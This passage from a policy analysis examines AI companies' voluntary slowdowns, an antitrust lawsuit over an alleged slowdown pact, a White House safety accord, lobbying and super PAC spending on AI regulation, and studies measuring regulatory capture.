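Anthropic also took several steps alone. It began working with embedded evaluators and paused model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

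The public gains much less than six weeks. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over its research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The forecasters estimate that the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

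These estimates do not measure how much the delay hurts Anthropic's business. A rival might gain up to six weeks in the market even if the world gained only two or three days of safety. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is". But investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cited Reuters. Shares can rise for many reasons, so one morning's trading is only weak evidence that the delay did the business little harm.

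A company that delays its own model while its competitors carry on is not taking part in a cartel. The delay is modest evidence that Amodei means what he says. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept delaying while a competitor overtook it.

Lifland criticises Amodei for asking for too little. Lifland expects that making advanced AI safe will take many years, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, the public should worry more that leading developers will present a small restraint as adequate than that they will restrain themselves too much.

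### Who checks the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but calls his September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and it wanted the government to make other companies adopt practices it already followed.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that while sitting beside its staff, they will eventually apply to work there. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that supervisors inside banks have real power because the government requires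 the banks to admit them.

This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluators, though Amodei had called from the start for governments to make them compulsory elsewhere. The objection also has little to do with entry barriers. A weak evaluator would hardly hinder a newcomer, but it could make a leading company look well supervised and so reduce demand for stricter rules, which would be closer to corrosive capture.

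Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. She thinks the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would not require a new agency or an agreement among competitors, and the companies would have less influence over its terms. But such enforcement usually follows the harm, and Amodei worries about disasters that no fine could undo. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also distrusts the companies but does not oppose new rules. He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

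### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei knew his second step might be illegal. He wrote that the government should help arrange the companies' discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

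The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Sharing methods for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a common release date. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law could discourage even useful cooperation such as joint safety tests. The lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

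The request had little chance politically. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. That is hard to establish, because companies planning an ordinary cartel have good reason to avoid announcing it and asking the government for permission. A vague waiver could still do damage, because companies could move from discussing safety to discussing release dates and prices.

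On September 18 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages for a nationwide class of customers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' approving replies as acceptance. They also argue that Anthropic's request for the waiver shows that the companies knew the legal danger, and that OpenAI's refusal to wait shows that they went ahead anyway.

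The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case therefore depends on whether the public replies amounted to a commitment. An executive who says the industry should slow down has expressed an opinion, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to them, but weeks of joint work on safety could have been lawful. The subscribers would also have to show that the companies offered worse products than they otherwise would have.

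In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety. Their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly oppose a formal antitrust exemption but welcome guidance. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a specific plan, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that the ruling on the engineers allows an agency to weigh safety against competition at all. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to avoid the dangers themselves.

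Guidance seems better than a waiver. It could let developers test jointly and share information about dangerous behaviour while leaving agreements on release dates open to challenge. But it would not stop private lawsuits such as the subscribers', or allow the limits on progress that Amodei wants. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest way to allow those limits.

### The White House accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for regulation. He asked why industry leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is a fair objection to the charge of regulatory capture, although it assumes the rules would be strict.

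On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

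- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it is not the agreement on pace that Amodei had proposed, and it gives critics little evidence of a cartel.

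The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write new safety standards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes a passage of the accord that says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The meetings deserve more attention than the accord itself. The president's signature does not protect the meetings from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

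Smaller developers seem to have had no part in the accord, since none appears in the press accounts as a signatory or as helping to write the text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg suggested the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Developers of open models had some representation, since Meta and Nvidia both publish them, but both companies have far larger budgets than a startup.

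The accord costs small companies nothing for now, because it binds only its six signatories. That would change if Congress copied its four layers into law without an exemption like California's. A laboratory with 30 employees would then need an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, which a company the size of Google can easily afford. The signatories could reduce suspicion by publishing their draft standards, inviting smaller developers to comment, and saying which changes they rejected.

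## Industry influence against regulation, and studies that measure it

Several of the companies that signed the White House accord have also worked to keep binding rules weak, which may amount to corrosive capture. This kind of capture gets less attention in the AI debate than entry barriers do, although it may be more common. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper that opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

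### OpenAI, Mistral and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Large language models did not fit this scheme well, because customers can put the same model to almost any use. In 2022 European legislators considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk regardless of how customers used them.

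OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, saying that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment covering systems whose text or pictures people might mistake for human work. *Time* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the US Senate to introduce AI licensing.

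The European Parliament's version of the law, adopted that June, did not class general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their developers a separate, shorter list of duties. OpenAI had lobbied for a change in this direction, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and OpenAI told *Time* that officials had asked for its comments. The stricter proposal was also flawed, because it would have placed heavy duties on small developers for uses they could not foresee. OpenAI opposed that proposal, although a company seeking a barrier to new competitors would have had reason to support it.

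Mistral, the French developer, started its campaign later and asked for more. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become an adviser to the company and a shareholder. Once known as a critic of the technology industry, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from the act's requirements. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei and colleagues, independently brought up his case. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the large models on which other products are built. Mistral used the argument against entry barriers to try to escape regulation. It said the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, because only the American giants could easily afford to comply with rules on models.

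Mistral got part of what it wanted. The final law, agreed in December 2023, kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models but exempted open models from some of them. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold above any model Mistral had released by then. In February 2024, Mistral launched its best model as a closed product and announced an investment by Microsoft. This angered some members of the European Parliament, because supporters had presented the exemptions as protecting independent European open models.

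It is hard to say how much Mistral's lobbying mattered, because the French government wanted a national AI champion anyway and Germany had its own developer to protect. The exemptions also help small developers generally, so they may have served the public and not just Mistral.

Pressure on the act continued after it became law. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that the drafters of its code of practice, who worked with industry, weakened the text at each stage until the human rights protections were optional. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months.

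### Overriding state laws

The main American campaign against AI rules has targeted the states. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal one. Companies have a fair argument for preemption, since a business with customers nationwide may otherwise have to follow dozens of different laws. If the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, the public loses nothing. Preemption looks like corrosive capture when Congress removes the state rules and puts little in their place.

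The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, without setting federal safety rules in their place. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. In March, OpenAI had publicly asked the White House for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

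Supporters failed again that autumn when they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state-level AI regulation, which overstates its effect because a president cannot repeal a state's law. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month. Senate talks on a federal replacement stalled in September 2026.

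Industry action is well documented here, but Congress has not changed the law. So far the push for preemption counts as attempted capture.

### Rival political funds

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who sits in Congress. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

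| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through gifts to an associated nonprofit, and Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the New York race | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

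AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. The totals exclude state races, where Meta has its own political funds.

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks on his race, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future beat its target without electing an opponent of regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of the funds on Leading the Future's side as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push them. Bores's defeat may still have served that aim,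 since a legislator in another state may now hesitate before sponsoring a similar bill, but nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write.

In the general election the network mostly avoided close contests. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First overstated its own success when it called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. It had lost the New York primary despite outspending its opponent, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Voters were angry about data centres, so the results are weak evidence about what they think of safety testing.

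The advertisements gave voters little information. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Candidates who win with the help of such ads have no mandate from voters to weaken AI rules, but they may well feel grateful to the donors.

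Anthropic's money deserves the same suspicion. According to Sledge, the company gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it went to elections. That condition is less strict than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and publicity, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigning. Still, Bores's best-known law puts its heaviest duties on companies such as Anthropic and exempts small ones, so supporting him was a poor way to keep out new competitors.

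*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few named individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the midterms. Its publisher, Campaign Legal Center, campaigns for stricter election finance laws and treats these donations as one operation. The report is right that a handful of rich donors had far more say than ordinary voters. But its total combines money for stronger rules with money against them, so it doesn't measure how hard the industry as a whole pushed in either direction.

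### What lobbying disclosures show

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. The 2026 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in this table come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Meta's 2026 figure is calculated from its second-quarter total and the change since the first quarter.

| Company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
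|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $13.8 million | about $13 million |
| Anthropic | about $1.3 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | about $1.2 million | $2.22 million |

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.2 million and well below Anthropic's $1.97 million. Meta remained far ahead in the third quarter with $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz's registered lobbying comes to a few million dollars a year at most, much less than the $50 million its two founders gave to Leading the Future.

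Lobbying spending has clearly grown. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. But POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* also implies that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the companies' figures above add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain some of the gap, because a company with its own lobbyists reports everything it spends on lobbying, including fees to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

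Lobbying disclosure forms list the subjects and bills on which a company lobbied, but not which side it took. Anthropic's filing would look the same whether the company had supported or opposed a testing law. The forms also don't divide the money by subject, and Meta lobbies on privacy, children's safety and much else. Most of the known money may be spent against regulation, but Public First has spent money in favor of it, so an AI safety advocate was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

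Federal lobbying reports leave out a good deal of influence, including lobbying of state governments, gifts to candidates and grants to universities. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register. Jensen Huang could therefore argue with the president in person about chip exports without registering.

Spending is also a poor predictor of success. Anthropic spent more than 1.5 times as much as Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, but the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market that June.

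### Seventeen interviews about influence

Filings don't show how companies persuade officials, so Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had watched them do it. The interviews took place online in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society groups, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The team found them through lists of experts, searches and personal referrals, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

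The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve. The answers covered 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. The interviewer then showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts separately, and the other two settled the few disagreements.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
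|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for research that needs a company's computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting people who build AI as the only real experts |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

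Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at that point. Another expected them to become so, 18 months before Leading the Future launched.

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Ordinary lobbying does not qualify. They also stress that officials need companies' knowledge. Their definition is still looser than Carpenter and Moss's, because it does not require intent. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured.

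Only three experts discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One thought developers had no use for regulatory barriers until they had built a successful business. That reason no longer applies, since Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are now each worth nearly $1 trillion. The other thought barriers made no difference in a market where a training run costs a billion dollars, but Kimi K3 has weakened that argument too.

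The ranking shows how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well the channel works. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Because nobody from a developer took part, the study reports outsiders' beliefs about companies' methods. These are useful, especially from congressional staffers who had sat in the meetings, but the researchers did not trace any company's request through to a change in a bill's text.

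### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure influence by coding news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss cases, and from these meetings and earlier research they built a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company or leave to work for one;
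- market influence, such as setting standards through an industry consortium;
- avoidance of the law, such as ignoring it, misinterpreting it or retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what a technology can do or playing down its risks.

They applied the list to two sets of articles. The first was a random sample of 25 of the 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the second, they searched Google News around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by words in the title and by relevance, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

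The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms across 89 of the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and avoidance of the law. In 49 articles, they also found an argument that served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most frequent, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to the national interest. These arguments are consistent with Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which experts described companies presenting safety as opposed to innovation and warning about China.

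The 89 articles do not measure a rate of capture, because the list includes lobbying of any kind, defined as communication intended to influence decisions. A company that asked for a stricter law would therefore count. Some other items do not involve influence over policy. For example, a developer that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking the law, but this does not change the law. Counting arguments as capture is also a problem, because a person can honestly say that regulation holds back innovation, and sometimes it does.

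The results also varied greatly by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum, where researchers interested in corporate influence had shared articles about it, but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Even the Reuters figure measures what reporters wrote about, and they are least likely to hear about successful private meetings. News around a summit is also full of speeches, which probably makes public argument look more important than quiet work on a legal definition.

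Two researchers coded each article independently. The mechanisms they identified matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus or dropped the label. This is an accepted method, but another team using the same list of mechanisms could easily get a total far from 249.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what caused any regulatory outcome, but they still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their catalogue is useful for that purpose mainly as a list of places to look for capture.

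### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Disclosure is the most popular remedy, and it could help against both forms of capture. If agencies published every meeting and every proposed edit, outsiders could see whether a company had asked for a weaker test or a definition that excluded its rivals. Wei and colleagues' experts mostly doubted that this would be enough. One thought publishing legislators' meetings with lobbyists would have only a slight effect, but another considered the existing American lobbying law effective because officials enforce it strictly.

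One reason for doubt is timing, since *Time* revealed OpenAI's paper on the AI Act six days after the European Parliament had adopted its text. Another is possible evasion of the disclosure rules. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the rules. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure and better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates. It also wants to overturn the court decisions that allow unlimited election spending, which would take many years if it happened at all.

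Independent expertise would make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are often the dominant companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for technical staff in government and for researchers outside industry. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models are a small example of the benefit, because Congress no longer had to rely on OpenAI's description of a competitor. But the source of funding matters, and some technical posts in government depend on outside money. A former congressional staffer also told the researchers that adding technical staff sometimes makes the strictest forms of regulation less likely. That could reflect industry influence, or staff noticing that a proposal would not work.

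Private regulators are another possible source of expertise. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes that governments license competing private regulators and let AI companies choose among them. A government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator selling its services to AI companies might help them cheat, so the government would still need well-funded experts of its own to detect this.

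The third group of safeguards limits how people move between jobs in government and industry. Research outside AI gives good reason to worry about this. Economists found that Washington lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for the connection. Another study found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

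There is less evidence that restrictions help. In 2007 Congress tightened the waiting periods before former members and senior staff may lobby their old colleagues. The political scientists Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman later found that the law modestly slowed the movement of staff into lobbying, but they did not show that it changed any legislation. Former members and staff can also still advise companies without contacting Congress.

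No study seems to have tested any of these safeguards on AI policy. Waiting periods would probably do more harm there than in most fields, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An engineer who could not return to industry for two years might never join a testing agency. Wei and colleagues suggest making government careers more attractive through better pay and training, which would also give officials less reason to please a future employer.
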